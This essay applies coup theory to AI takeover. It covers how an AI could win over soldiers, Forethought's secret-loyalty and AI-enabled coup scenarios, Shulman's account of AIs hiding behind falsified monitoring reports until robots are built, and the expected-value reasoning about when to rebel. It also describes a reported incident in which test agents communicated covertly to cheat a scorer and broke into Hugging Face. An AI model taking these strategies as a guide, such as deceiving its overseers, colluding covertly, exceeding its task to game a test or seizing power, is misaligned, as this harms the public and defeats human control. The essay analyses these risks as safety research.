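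Albrecht and colleagues confirm that coups from the top are much more likely to succeed, but they define "the top" by political position instead of rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser, for example, was a colonel when he led Egypt's 1952 coup from outside the ruling elite, and he was still a colonel when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954. By then he belonged to the ruling junta, so the second coup came from the top. Rank and position usually go together, but no general was among the plotters in 40 of the coups they class as coming from the political elite.

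The link between rank and success fits Singh's theory, but it doesn't rule out the others. Generals also command more troops, which would help them if coups work like battles, and they may have more political allies, which would help them if coups work like elections. Cases where the weaker side won, such as Moscow in 1991, are better evidence for Singh's theory because the battle theory predicts the opposite.

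### Loyalty, ideology and rival forces

Orbach accepts the core of Singh's theory but doubts that it holds everywhere. Singh's data begin in 1950, so they omit the many coups of the 1920s and 1930s in Europe, China and Japan, and the heavy reliance on Ghana may have made African conditions look universal. NoonPost, using Powell and Thyne's data, reports that 109 of Africa's 220 coup attempts succeeded. That rate is not unusual, but coups in Africa could still succeed for different reasons than coups elsewhere.

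Orbach mainly objects that Singh dismisses ideology. In Germany on 20 July 1944, many officers at first believed the plotters' assurances that the whole army was with them. But the plotters had not captured the radio stations, and that evening the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on air that Hitler was alive. Even some of the plotters' supporters then deserted them. The plotters kept claiming universal support, but nobody believed them, because both sides took for granted that German soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler lived.

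In Japan in February 1936, junior officers leading more than a thousand soldiers murdered several political and military leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. Some generals sympathised, and undecided officers began to think that the rebels would win. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to suppress the rising and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. The rebels regarded his authority as divine and had claimed to be saving him from bad advisers, so no one with influence could go on supporting them, and the rising ended within days.

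These cases are stronger evidence against Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter than against the coordination theory. German and Japanese officers were still trying to predict what their colleagues would do, and they used ideology to do it. The emperor's order was a focal point in Schelling's sense, since every officer knew that every other officer would feel bound by it. Plotters might find it much easier to sway an army without such shared beliefs by making a broadcast.

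Ideology can also affect an officer's choice directly. Suppose the commander in the model loses something by breaking his oath, whether or not the coup succeeds. If that loss is 0.5, he needs a 90% chance of success before he will join. If it is 1 or more, he will not join even a coup that is certain to succeed. One officer like this makes little difference, but if his colleagues know there are many, they will expect less support for the coup and be more reluctant to join it.

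Singh also gives civilians little weight unless they can influence officers, and the failed Turkish coup of July 2016 has caused some disagreement about his account. The plotters occupied a major television station and claimed to have taken power. President Erdoğan spoke to the country through a mobile phone, the main opposition parties condemned the coup, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach says that the plotters did just what Singh would have recommended and failed anyway. Singh told WNYC Studios that plotters must also shut down the stations they are not using, so by his standard they did only part of what was needed. Orbach would reply that no one can silence every channel in a modern country, which seems right. Plotters today probably can't rely on being the only people on the air, and have to convince others that they are winning while their opponents dispute it, as Yeltsin did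 in 1991.

Finally, the model treats all commanders as alike, but many rulers deliberately set up guards and militias outside the regular army, with separate commanders and members often recruited from the ruler's own region or ethnic group. These forces have little to gain by changing sides, because their members expect to lose their jobs, and perhaps their lives, under any other ruler. They also make it harder for plotters to claim that everyone has joined them. Nkrumah had such a guard regiment, and it fought for him in February 1966 when most of the army did not. The regiment delayed the plotters but did not stop them, and the army's resentment of its privileges was one of the reasons officers gave for overthrowing him.

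## How an AI could win over armed people, or do without them

Nkrumah's guards fought for him partly because they had little future under anyone else. Most soldiers have more choice, and they tend to follow whoever they expect their colleagues to follow. An AI that wanted to take over a state would need these soldiers' support or a way to do without it. It might convince them that it was going to win, work through a person who had replaced them with machines, or control the machines itself.

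### Could soldiers rally to an AI?

In his interview with Patel, Carl Shulman says the conquistadors became a "Schelling point for coalitions to form", or a focal point. The Spaniards' local allies did most of the fighting in Mexico, and he thinks human factions could similarly do much of the work of subjugating humanity for an AI, each trying to get the best outcome for itself.

For armed people to gather around an AI in this way, they would need four things.

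1. They know who is asking for their obedience.
2. They have good reason to think it is winning.
3. They hear its claim in public, so that each of them knows the others have heard it too.
4. They believe what it promises to those who join.

An AI would have trouble with the first of these. When Kotoka announced his coup on Ghanaian radio, officers knew his name and that he commanded a brigade. An AI holds no rank, so it would have even less standing than the lieutenant who failed at the same station a year later. Soldiers might not know which system was addressing them, or whether a foreign intelligence service was posing as one. An AI could sign its messages to prove that they all came from the same sender, but soldiers couldn't tell from a signature how many troops the sender had.

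An AI could demonstrate some kinds of strength, for example by cutting off a city's electricity at a time it had announced. That would show it could do damage, but not that the army had accepted it. Shulman suggests that an AI might need few human allies if it made their weapons much more effective. He says that early in the two Iraq wars, American forces inflicted roughly 100 casualties for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons were better aimed. In the coordination model, such an advantage reduces the share of units that a coup needs, so a commander who would stay out of a coup that needed half the army might join one that needed a tenth.

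Forged messages make every public claim of victory easier to doubt. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 20% chance that the chief of staff has joined a coup, and then sees a video in which the chief of staff says so. If the officer thinks there was only a 1% chance that such a video would appear if the chief of staff had not joined, he should be about 96% sure that the claim is true. If good forgeries are so common that he puts that chance at 50%, he should be only 33% sure.

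Such doubt usually helps the existing government, because an officer who can't tell what is happening will probably carry on as before. But it also makes the government's own messages harder to believe. Goebbels helped defeat the German officers' plot of July 1944 by announcing that Hitler was alive, and Erdoğan rallied his supporters in 2016 by speaking through a mobile phone. Soldiers who suspected a forgery might have ignored either message. An AI that only needed the army to stay in its barracks could therefore gain from the confusion, even if no soldier obeyed it.

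A commander also has to believe that the AI will keep its word. In the payoff model, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, he needs more than an 80% chance of success. Now suppose that an AI which won and then broke its promise would cost him as much as a failed coup. With *p* as the chance that the AI wins and *q* as the chance that it then keeps its word, he joins only if

*p* × *q* > 0.8

If he puts the chance that it will keep its word at 75%, he won't join even if it is certain to win.

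Threats can make up for a doubtful promise. If the AI would also make him lose 4 for staying out once it had won, he joins if

*p* > 4 ÷ (4 + 5*q*)

Someone who thought the promise equally likely to be true or false would then join if the AI's chance of winning was above about 62%. Shulman describes a choice like this when Patel suggests that a government would rather let most of its people die than surrender to an AI. He answers that its leaders would be choosing between certain death now and promises that might or might not be true. He also notes that a powerful AI would need few of its resources to treat its helpers well. That makes the promise easy to keep, but it gives the AI no reason to keep it once nobody can punish it for breaking it. Shulman himself points out that the Spaniards' allies eventually became subjects too.

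An AI could avoid many of these difficulties by hiding behind a human proxy, such as a general whom soldiers already know and trust. It could also use a source that they already consult. In a scenario from Forethought, most officers in an army use the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. A few plotters take control of it and have it tell all the officers at once that the coup has wide support and is almost certain to succeed. Each officer reads this privately, but he knows his colleagues use the same adviser and can guess what it has told them, so the advice works much like a broadcast. A misaligned adviser could do the same without human plotters. The trick would fail if officers phoned one another quickly enough, and it would be much harder if they used advisers from several companies.

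### Coups without human supporters

In the April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can operate robots capable of replacing soldiers. They stress that such systems would be far more capable than any available when the report was published.

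The argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and on workers, who can strike. AI could remove this check on rulers in three ways.

The first is singular loyalty, in which the AI systems in an institution obey one person. Forethought imagines a country that replaces soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he should be able to command them. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without clearly settling which comes first, and in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders. No one has to be planning a coup when the robots enter service. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient subordinates, and already have some legitimate authority. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do in a constitutional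 crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law requires.

Robots that obey the plotter also change the calculation for the human soldiers who remain. If a coup needs a share *k* of all units and obedient machines make up a share *m*, the share of the human units it still needs is

(*k* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

The table assumes that the coup needs half of all units and that a machine unit counts as much as a human one. The last column shows what a commander would think if he considered every level of support among the other human units equally likely.

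| Obedient machines as a share of all units | Share of human units the coup still needs | Chance of success as he sees it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 33% | 67% |
| 40% | 17% | 83% |
| 50% | None | 100% |

He needs more than an 80% chance of success before he joins, so in the model hardly any human units join when 25% of the army is automated, and nearly all join when 40% is. These figures depend on invented payoffs, but they illustrate why Forethought thinks even a partly automated army could be a serious danger, since machines can make a coup look likely enough to succeed that people support it too.

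An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, the executive could have them build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after that. Armed forces might eventually buy systems descended from these. Researchers have already trained models whose aims stay hidden until a certain condition occurs, though Forethought describes today's versions as basic and easy to discover.

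One of the greatest dangers in an ordinary conspiracy is that somebody will talk. If a plotter has to approach 20 officers and each has a 5% chance of reporting him, he has only about a 36% chance of approaching them all without being reported. A plotter whose machines are secretly loyal to him avoids this danger because he doesn't have to approach anyone. But a secret force can't frighten anyone until he reveals it, and even then he has to convince human commanders that it is as large as he claims.

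The third change is exclusive access, in which a few people can use far more capable AI than everyone else. Training costs are rising, and one company might pull ahead once AI speeds up its research. A government might also merge the leading projects for security reasons. Inside the winning project, AI could replace most of the researchers who now use its best models, and senior leaders could demand unrestricted use for themselves. Those leaders could then plan better than their opponents, break into military systems, or design weapons without involving engineers who might raise the alarm. They would lose much of this advantage if their opponents had equally capable AI.

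Each of the three can help produce the others. A company leader whose AI workforce openly obeys him can use it to create secret loyalties, and exclusive access can prevent outsiders from detecting them.

### Would armed forces allow this?

One objection is that armed forces are too cautious to hand their weapons to machines that one person could turn against the state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree that armies will be careful, but they expect competition with rivals to overcome much of this caution, particularly in a war. When the enemy already has robots, they add, a warning about coups is easy to dismiss as speculative.

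Testing might expose an AI system's secret loyalty before an army buys it. Forethought grants that detection will improve along with concealment, so it does not claim that concealment will necessarily succeed. But it worries that inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or too little access to its training data. Years before the army inspects the weapons, someone may also have corrupted the systems that design them.

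Hacking may also fail, because an attacker would need to break into a great many weapons at once. Forethought replies that if one company's AI designs most of them in a hurry, they may share the same faults. This reply depends on the attacker having much better AI than everyone else, since defenders with equally good AI could look for the shared faults first.

A leader bent on taking power might try to remove the safeguards, but according to the report, he can't remove all of them alone. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people will resist losing their share of control. Many potential usurpers are also opportunists who wouldn't try without an easy chance. Safeguards do seem likely to deter opportunists, but they offer less protection against someone like Hitler, who spent months dismantling the checks on his office.

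Several proposed safeguards would work by restoring the coordination problem that AI removes. If a large group of robots acts only on orders that several officials have approved, a plotter has to persuade those officials, and each of them has to wonder what the others will do. If weapons come from several suppliers, a plotter needs more than one corrupted system. Sharing capable AI with legislators and auditors gives the people who might resist a coup some of the help its planners have.

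Forethought also wants military AI to refuse illegal orders, even when a commander insists that they are legal. This protects against human usurpers, who could use a robot army for a coup if it obeyed whoever commanded it. But it increases the reliance on the machines' own judgement, and robots that decide for themselves which orders to obey could take part in an AI takeover. The report therefore suggests adding a remote off-switch that works independently of the AI's judgement. Somebody has to control that switch, and a usurper would try to get hold of it.

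In an AI-enabled coup, unlike an AI takeover, a person ends up in charge, at least at first. Such a coup could happen even if engineers had solved misalignment, since a perfectly obedient AI might obey the wrong person. Forethought thinks that if they hadn't, a usurper might succeed for a while with AI systems that only pretended to serve him, and that these systems could then seize power themselves. He would have been their unwitting proxy, and he would already have removed the soldiers and officials who could have helped him resist. An obviously misaligned AI would be less dangerous in this respect, because few people would stage a coup with it.

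### An army that stops taking orders

Shulman describes a takeover in which AI systems control the weapons and no human usurper is involved. It begins when the systems gain control of the computers that people use to monitor and correct them. Nobody notices, and the reports continue to look good. Meanwhile, rival countries automate their industries and armed forces because each fears falling behind. A country that is a year or two ahead can hold back from building robot armies that might turn on it, but when the race is close, governments may take the risk. Shulman told Patel that a government might eventually give its mostly automated armed forces an order and find that they ignore it.

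In this scenario few human soldiers are left, so the AI systems don't have to convince any that the takeover will succeed. They only have to coordinate with one another. Shulman assumes that all of them would welcome a takeover and act at the same time, so that none is left to stop the rest. Patel objected that people would surely not give a single AI control of all the robots. Shulman replied that separate controls wouldn't help if AI systems had designed all the software and left it open to one another. His reply holds only if people have no independent way to check the software, such as the outside audits that Forethought recommends.

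The AIs might also disagree about when to act. Waiting lets people build more robots for them, but it gives people more time to discover the plot, and a newer model may replace the present one. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success if it acts now, and that an attempt several years later would have a 60% chance. If there is a 50% chance that the plot stays secret until then, and a 10% chance that the models in use by that time share its aims, waiting gives it a

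0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3%

chance of getting what it wants, so it does better to act now. If the chance of like-minded successors were 50%, waiting would give it a 15% chance. Shulman expects that some AIs would prefer to move early for this reason. An early attempt would be less likely to succeed and might warn people in time to prevent a better one.

### Whether copies have to trust each other

Soldiers hesitate to join a coup because they don't know what their colleagues will do. A copy of an AI model doesn't have to worry about acting alone if it expects the other copies to respond to the same situation in the same way. In the payoff model, a commander surrounded by exact copies of himself would compare only two outcomes, one where everyone joins and one where no one does, and would join if he preferred the first.

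Real copies face different situations. One may be booking flights while another tests software, and they may have received different instructions. A copy invited to rebel can't be sure the invitation came from another copy, since developers might have sent it as a test. Copies with the same character may also have different interests. Two copies that each care only about completing their own task could compete for the same computer, as identical twins can compete for the same job.

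Shulman suggests that copies may also care less than soldiers do about their own survival. Developers constantly start and stop individual copies during training, so a goal that lasts through training is unlikely to depend much on any one copy surviving. That would make rebellion attractive at worse odds. In the payoff model, if a participant loses only 0.25 from failure instead of 4, the chance of success it needs falls from 80% to 20%.

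This reasoning applies best to copies of one model. Systems from different companies would have less reason to expect the same behaviour from one another, and Shulman accepts that AI factions might fight among themselves. When Patel asked how AIs would coordinate, Shulman answered that people can't easily prevent hidden communication. Patel agreed that this was one of the more straightforward parts of the story, though in 2023 neither had a large real case to point to.

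### The attack on Hugging Face

In one such case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

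OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. A mistake in the test made a large share of the tasks impossible. Some agents looked for a way to cheat and found they could leave messages for others in a shared system. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote in its reasoning. Within a few hours more than 50 were exchanging messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 had taken part. About 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face.

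The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out the answers that would earn a pass, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR used AI tools to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, though METR did not have time to check the classifications closely. In fact, OpenAI had not set up the scorer to look for cheating, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

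OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model and calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that its alignment work had failed as much as its security had.

### What the agents did about trust

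About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the internal research model, and they cooperated well. METR noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. They divided the work, appointed coordinators and invented rules for objecting to one another's plans. The rules did not always work, since one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. When an agent found a way into part of Hugging Face's systems, others quickly dropped what they were doing to help, and the share of agents on the message board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. This resembles soldiers rushing to join the side that looks likely to win, although the agents may just have turned to the most promising work.

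Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. This is evidence that copies can accept individual losses for a group, as Shulman predicted. But many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances, and one described its sacrifice as rational for that reason. Others still gave some weight to their own results. One agent promised to take part, tried to delay, and seems to have gone ahead only after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Another dropped a risky experiment because the likely benefit didn't justify the danger to its own task.

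The agents also could not assume that a message came from the agent it named, even though they were copies of one model. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody had intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages, and at least 19 were doing so by the end of that day. At least one agent refused to join the attack, reasoning that the activity was malicious. In a plot that depended on secrecy, a single refusal could matter a great deal if the agent that refused also alerted people.

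The agents may have been willing to help because of their training. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. They may have treated requests on the message board partly as instructions. METR did not investigate this explanation. It also relied heavily on AI models to read the enormous records, and one of those models had taken part in the attack. METR warns that this analysis may contain errors or make the agents look better coordinated than they were.

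Even so, the attack is good evidence that isolated copies can find each other and organise on a large scale without any person planning it. An event from the previous week is stronger evidence. In June, agents had been leaving messages for one another in the same kind of shared system. After their activity caused an outage, OpenAI replaced that system with a new one on 6 July, which erased the messages. By 8 July, a new set of agents had started communicating again. They had the same abilities and similar problems to solve, and several of them had the same idea independently. So if developers catch one group of copies and delete its plans, the next group may produce similar ones.

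### Why it says less about seizing power

The agents wanted to pass a test, and controlling Hugging Face was useful only for that. They shared an interest in cheating because a general method of cheating would have helped nearly all of them. Copies with different tasks might not have such an obvious common interest in a takeover. The agents also risked only a test result, whereas a soldier who joins a failed coup may lose his life.

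The agents also did not try to gain the obedience of armed people, or of anyone else. METR reports that in one case ethical concerns stopped them from manipulating a person who controlled data they wanted. They operated with fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its products, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the safeguards on those products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. METR thinks that one set of these safeguards, the filters against dangerous hacking, would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

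One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one we get. The case for alarm doesn't depend on the agents having wanted power, because they recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway for a test score. Agents with the same motive could do much more harm if they had a more important task and controlled more important systems.

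The attack ended without anyone having to fight the agents, which also matters for the comparison with a coup. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of those that remained noticed that their access no longer worked and decided to wait. Agents went on compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but people could still stop them by switching off computers and cancelling passwords. The automated army in Shulman's scenario could shoot at people who tried to do the same.

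## Taking over a working state or replacing human civilisation

An AI that commanded an army of robots would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips. People who stage coups hardly have to think about such things, because the workers who provide them usually keep working no matter who is in power.

### Why a coup is cheap

Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (1968, revised 2016) explains how plotters can seize a state from within. According to Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999), the book has influenced nearly everyone's thinking about coups. Luttwak assumes that plotters have no mass following and do not command the armed forces when they start planning. He writes that their power therefore has to come "from the state itself". They infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to take control of the rest away from the government.

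A coup relies on the way modern states work. Most officials serve the state, not the ruler personally, so they can keep their posts when the ruler changes. A bureaucracy is also too large to manage without fixed procedures, so officials carry out an order if it comes from the right office at the right level. Luttwak compares this bureaucracy to a machine. Plotters use the parts they have captured to take control of the rest, and that control is useful after the coup only if officials still carry out orders.

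The end of colonial rule was a peaceful example of taking over a working state. The departing powers gave the new leaders control of the army, police, tax collectors and administrators, who went on working much as before. The new rulers did not have to know how to collect taxes, just as successful plotters do not have to know how to grow wheat or run a power station. If 500 plotters take over a country of 20 million people, there are 40,000 people for each plotter, and the plotters had to recruit almost none of them.

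Luttwak doesn't think this works everywhere. He writes that plotters could seize power in Britain but not keep it for long, because the public and the civil service understand what makes a government legitimate and would act to restore one.

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. Most of the elected government fled, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off much of the city's gas and electricity. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days, though his troops still held the capital.

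Kapp's coup failed because a usurper needs people to obey him, and too few did. An AI that took over a working state would also need people to obey it. If it meant to remove people altogether, however, it would destroy the state it had just captured and would have to get their work done some other way.

### The objection from material needs

AI systems run on chips that wear out and need a constant supply of power. Making new ones is among the most complicated things people do. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and it uses parts from specialised suppliers in many countries. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. New factories take years to build. TSMC started work on its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there at the end of 2024.

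Robots are a long way from taking over this work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, roughly 9% more than a year earlier. Most are arms that repeat a few movements in a space designed around them. Companies have begun using humanoid robots in factories and warehouses, mainly to move parts and boxes, which is much easier than repairing a power station.

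Suppose an AI killed everyone tomorrow. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, half would be gone in less than seven years. Its electricity would fail much sooner, since many power stations need regular deliveries of fuel and all of them need repairs.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, sets out one sceptic's version of the objection, which is that AI systems can't sustain or reproduce themselves without human infrastructure. The sceptic expects superintelligence to arrive before that changes, so even a very powerful AI would depend on people. If it brought down civilisation, it would die out and some humans would survive.

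The most developed version comes from Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute this. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

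The team did find two more dangerous possibilities. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, though the AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Neither could happen by accident, in Vermeer's view. An AI would need four things to succeed:

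- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that could cause it;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to carry on without human support.

The last requirement is the objection from material needs. To kill everyone, the AI would have to keep working after society had begun to collapse, when it would be losing its own suppliers. Vermeer describes what such an AI would need, but he grants that somebody could build one with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to.

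The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would not need to hurry, because people who had lost control would probably not regain it. The AI could therefore take billions of years to carry out its plans. This is a good answer if the AI is already self-sufficient, but otherwise delay would weaken its position, since its hardware would decay while the survivors had children. The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* are in a similar position after they kill almost everyone.

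*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that a superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without human help, and that it might embed itself so deeply in power grids and financial networks that switching it off would disrupt society. But an AI that stole money could use it to buy chips only while people were still making them. Embedding itself would make people more dependent on the AI without making the AI less dependent on people. Each side could then badly harm the other, and the outcome of a conflict would depend on which could hold out longer.

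The objection is a strong argument against early extinction but a much weaker one against an AI takeover, because an AI could rule the people it needed. Those who fear that a takeover would lead to extinction have to explain how the AI could later stop needing people.

### Ruling people first and replacing them later

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, the essay about an AI that backs would-be dictators, argues that the dictators of the twentieth century could order their subjects to build whatever the armed forces needed, and notes that "Stalin did get the bomb, after all". The essay considers this enough power for an AI that plans to discard its "biological bootloader". The phrase refers to humanity, by analogy with the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

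One reader asked what an AI would do with its power if it could persuade anyone of anything but could not run civilisation without people, for example because it could not solve robotics. The reader wondered how its rule would differ from that of a company boss who fixed a set of values and convinced everyone to live by them. Another reader answered that the AI would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the introduction of robots that could run civilisation by themselves, and then take over. That reader added that everything except the takeover would probably also happen if alignment really had been solved.

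That last remark is worrying because it means people couldn't tell from the spread of robots whether a takeover was coming. They would need some other way to check what the AI was aiming at. The answer also doesn't address part of the question. The AI in question can't solve robotics, so human engineers would have to do it. A persuasive AI could get them more money and fewer regulations, but that wouldn't guarantee that their robots worked.

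The example of Stalin is also weaker evidence than it seems. Soviet scientists tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans, with the help of spies. Later Soviet leaders put great effort into microchips, again with stolen designs, but their industry stayed behind. A state could build a bomb largely from its own resources, but making advanced chips takes a steady supply of very precise materials and tools that no country produces entirely by itself. An AI that ruled through one dictator would control only part of the supply chain it needed, so it would have to rule several countries or trade with them.

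An AI could also use the biological threats that Shulman described to Patel to make governments leave it alone while it built robots that could survive without humanity. Frightened leaders might agree to this more readily than to obeying the AI, because it would require less of people. The AI would still need somewhere to build and its first machines, and people would know exactly what it was doing.

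### Waiting while people build the robots

In Shulman's scenario of an army that stops taking orders, the AI systems stay hidden until people have built the army. He told Patel that they would wait because giant server farms are limited in number and easy to identify, and people could destroy them until the AI either controlled human society or had machines that could operate without it. By the time the army disobeyed, people would also have built most of the chip factories and robots that the AI needed to replace human workers.

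This reply deals with the objection better than the plan to rule through dictators does, because the AI doesn't have to organise the replacement of human labour. People are already trying to bring it about. Patel asked whether the complicated global supply chain would make AI systems easy to disrupt. Shulman thought the supply chain would help humans a little if the AI systems showed their intentions early, but not if it was making everything the systems needed. He thought it mattered mainly because it gave governments a chance to regulate AI beforehand, while advanced chips still came from a few places.

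But the AI has to stay hidden until the building is finished, and Shulman calls the position of AI conspirators "astonishingly difficult". Training constantly pushes them towards the answers people rate most highly. If people ask for a plan to suppress a robot rebellion, the AIs have to supply one that looks very good. He compares them to revolutionaries who must always give the authorities the report they most want to read, even when that report would expose the plot. This is one reason he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at only one in four or one in five in 2023.

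How long the building takes therefore matters a great deal. If people had a 10% chance of discovering the plot each year, it would have a 73% chance of staying secret for three years but only 35% for ten.

People might also never automate all work, because companies automate to save money and automating some jobs may not save any. A firm might keep a few hundred engineers to repair its most delicate machines because training robots for such rare work would cost more than the engineers' salaries. An economy in which robots did 99% of the work would be extremely rich, but it would still stop if the people who did the other 1% went on strike and the spare parts ran out.

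### How fast robots could multiply

Robots that build robots could shorten the wait. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which the essay estimates could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year using today's physical technology. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

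The number of industrial robots now doubles about every eight years. The table shows how long it would take to get from 4.7 million robots to 3.6 billion, roughly the number of workers in the world. That requires between nine and ten doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 3.6 billion robots |
|---|---|
| Eight years, as now | 77 years |
| One year | Nearly 10 years |
| Three months | 2.4 years |
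| Two weeks | About 4 months |

A robot that worked day and night might do the work of four people, which would save two doublings. But most of today's robots could not do an ordinary worker's job, so the count would have to start with new and far more capable machines.

Davidson and Hadshar's one-year estimate assumes that AI can already do all the thinking involved, from designing a factory to working out why a pump has failed. It also describes an industry as a whole, which can grow only as fast as its slowest essential part. The number of robot arms might double every year, but if each new chip plant took three years to build, a shortage of chips would soon slow robot production. Better planning and round-the-clock work could speed up construction, but nobody knows by how much.

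Human labour can be the slowest part too. Suppose that making and maintaining a robot takes 100 hours of work, and robots can do 90 of them. The same number of people can then support ten times as many robots as before. If robots can do 99 of the hours, it becomes a hundred times as many. In general,

increase in the number of robots = 1 ÷ share of the work that people still do

The increase stays limited until that share falls to zero, so an economy can grow very rich from robots long before its machines are self-sufficient.

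An AI might not need to replace the whole economy. Shulman suggested to Patel that a much smaller set of flexible machines could act as a seed. The set could be less efficient than today's specialised factories, as long as it made more parts than it lost to decay. An AI with a few such seeds in remote places could survive a war that destroyed everything else, so threats to destroy its servers would no longer restrain it.

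Shulman calls this a very extreme technological demand. With present technology the seed would have to be very large, and a small one would require inventions that the AI had not yet made. The seed must also be able to make every part it can't do without. If it can make only 999 out of 1,000, it will stop working when its stock of the last one runs out. Shulman also mentions biological machinery of the kind Yudkowsky imagines, but because people doubt whether it would work, he prefers to argue from methods that need less new technology.

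Fast growth would shorten the time an AI depended on human workers, and so the time those workers had to notice a plot and refuse to cooperate. It would not by itself take anything from the people who owned the robots.

### Whether AI power means human disempowerment

Bales argues that AI can gain power without people losing it, and distinguishes two kinds of power. One is the ability to get things done, which several people can gain together. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients gain years of life. The other is power over somebody, and when one party holds that illegitimately, another is always subject to it. Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to seek the ability to get things done, but whether this would disempower people depends on how the AI got that ability and how it used it.

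An AI might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this makes sense only within a range of ability that he calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weaker AI could not control people, and a much stronger one would gain little from their labour and have little to fear from their interference. Human usurpers are always in this zone because they are strong enough to take power but still need workers. An AI might pass through it quickly. Bales also allows that the zone may not exist, since any AI able to control people might be able to manage without them.

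Even within that zone, force might not be the best choice. Countries often get what they want from one another by trade, since war is expensive and even the stronger side may lose. People attacked by an AI would probably try to shut it down, and they could use any AI systems they still controlled. Hiring people could be safer than enslaving them. Bales adds that an AI could also use economic pressure to gain power over people, but the argument for serious disempowerment then becomes more complicated.

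Patel raised the related point with Shulman that conquerors usually have a reason to spare the people they conquer, because much of a territory's value lies in its population. An AI that had no use for workers would lack that reason. Shulman replied that it depends, since a fight can leave even the winner worse off than those who stayed out of it. Being useful to an AI gives people some protection, but it also gives the AI a reason to control them.

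An AI could harm people without ruling them if it took land, energy or materials that they needed. Bales thinks this risk depends mostly on how broad the AI's goals are. A system that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs very few resources, while one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more. An AI with a broad enough goal might leave people too little to live on, even if they were no threat to it and had nothing to offer it.

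Bales concludes that the case for expecting AI systems to disempower humanity is relatively strong if those systems are far more capable than people, have very broad goals and seek power without limit. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and the question unsettled.

### Three places a takeover could end

Whether AI still needs people, and whether any people are left, gives three possible end states.

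| End state | What the AI needs | What people could still do | How far the comparison with coups reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules people it needs | Their obedience | Strike, sabotage, withhold supplies | Most of the way |
| AI rules people it does not need | Self-sufficiency and control of force | Perhaps bargain or retaliate, if they kept weapons or had AI allies | Only to the seizure of power |
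| AI without people | Self-sufficiency and a way to kill everyone | Nothing | Not at all |

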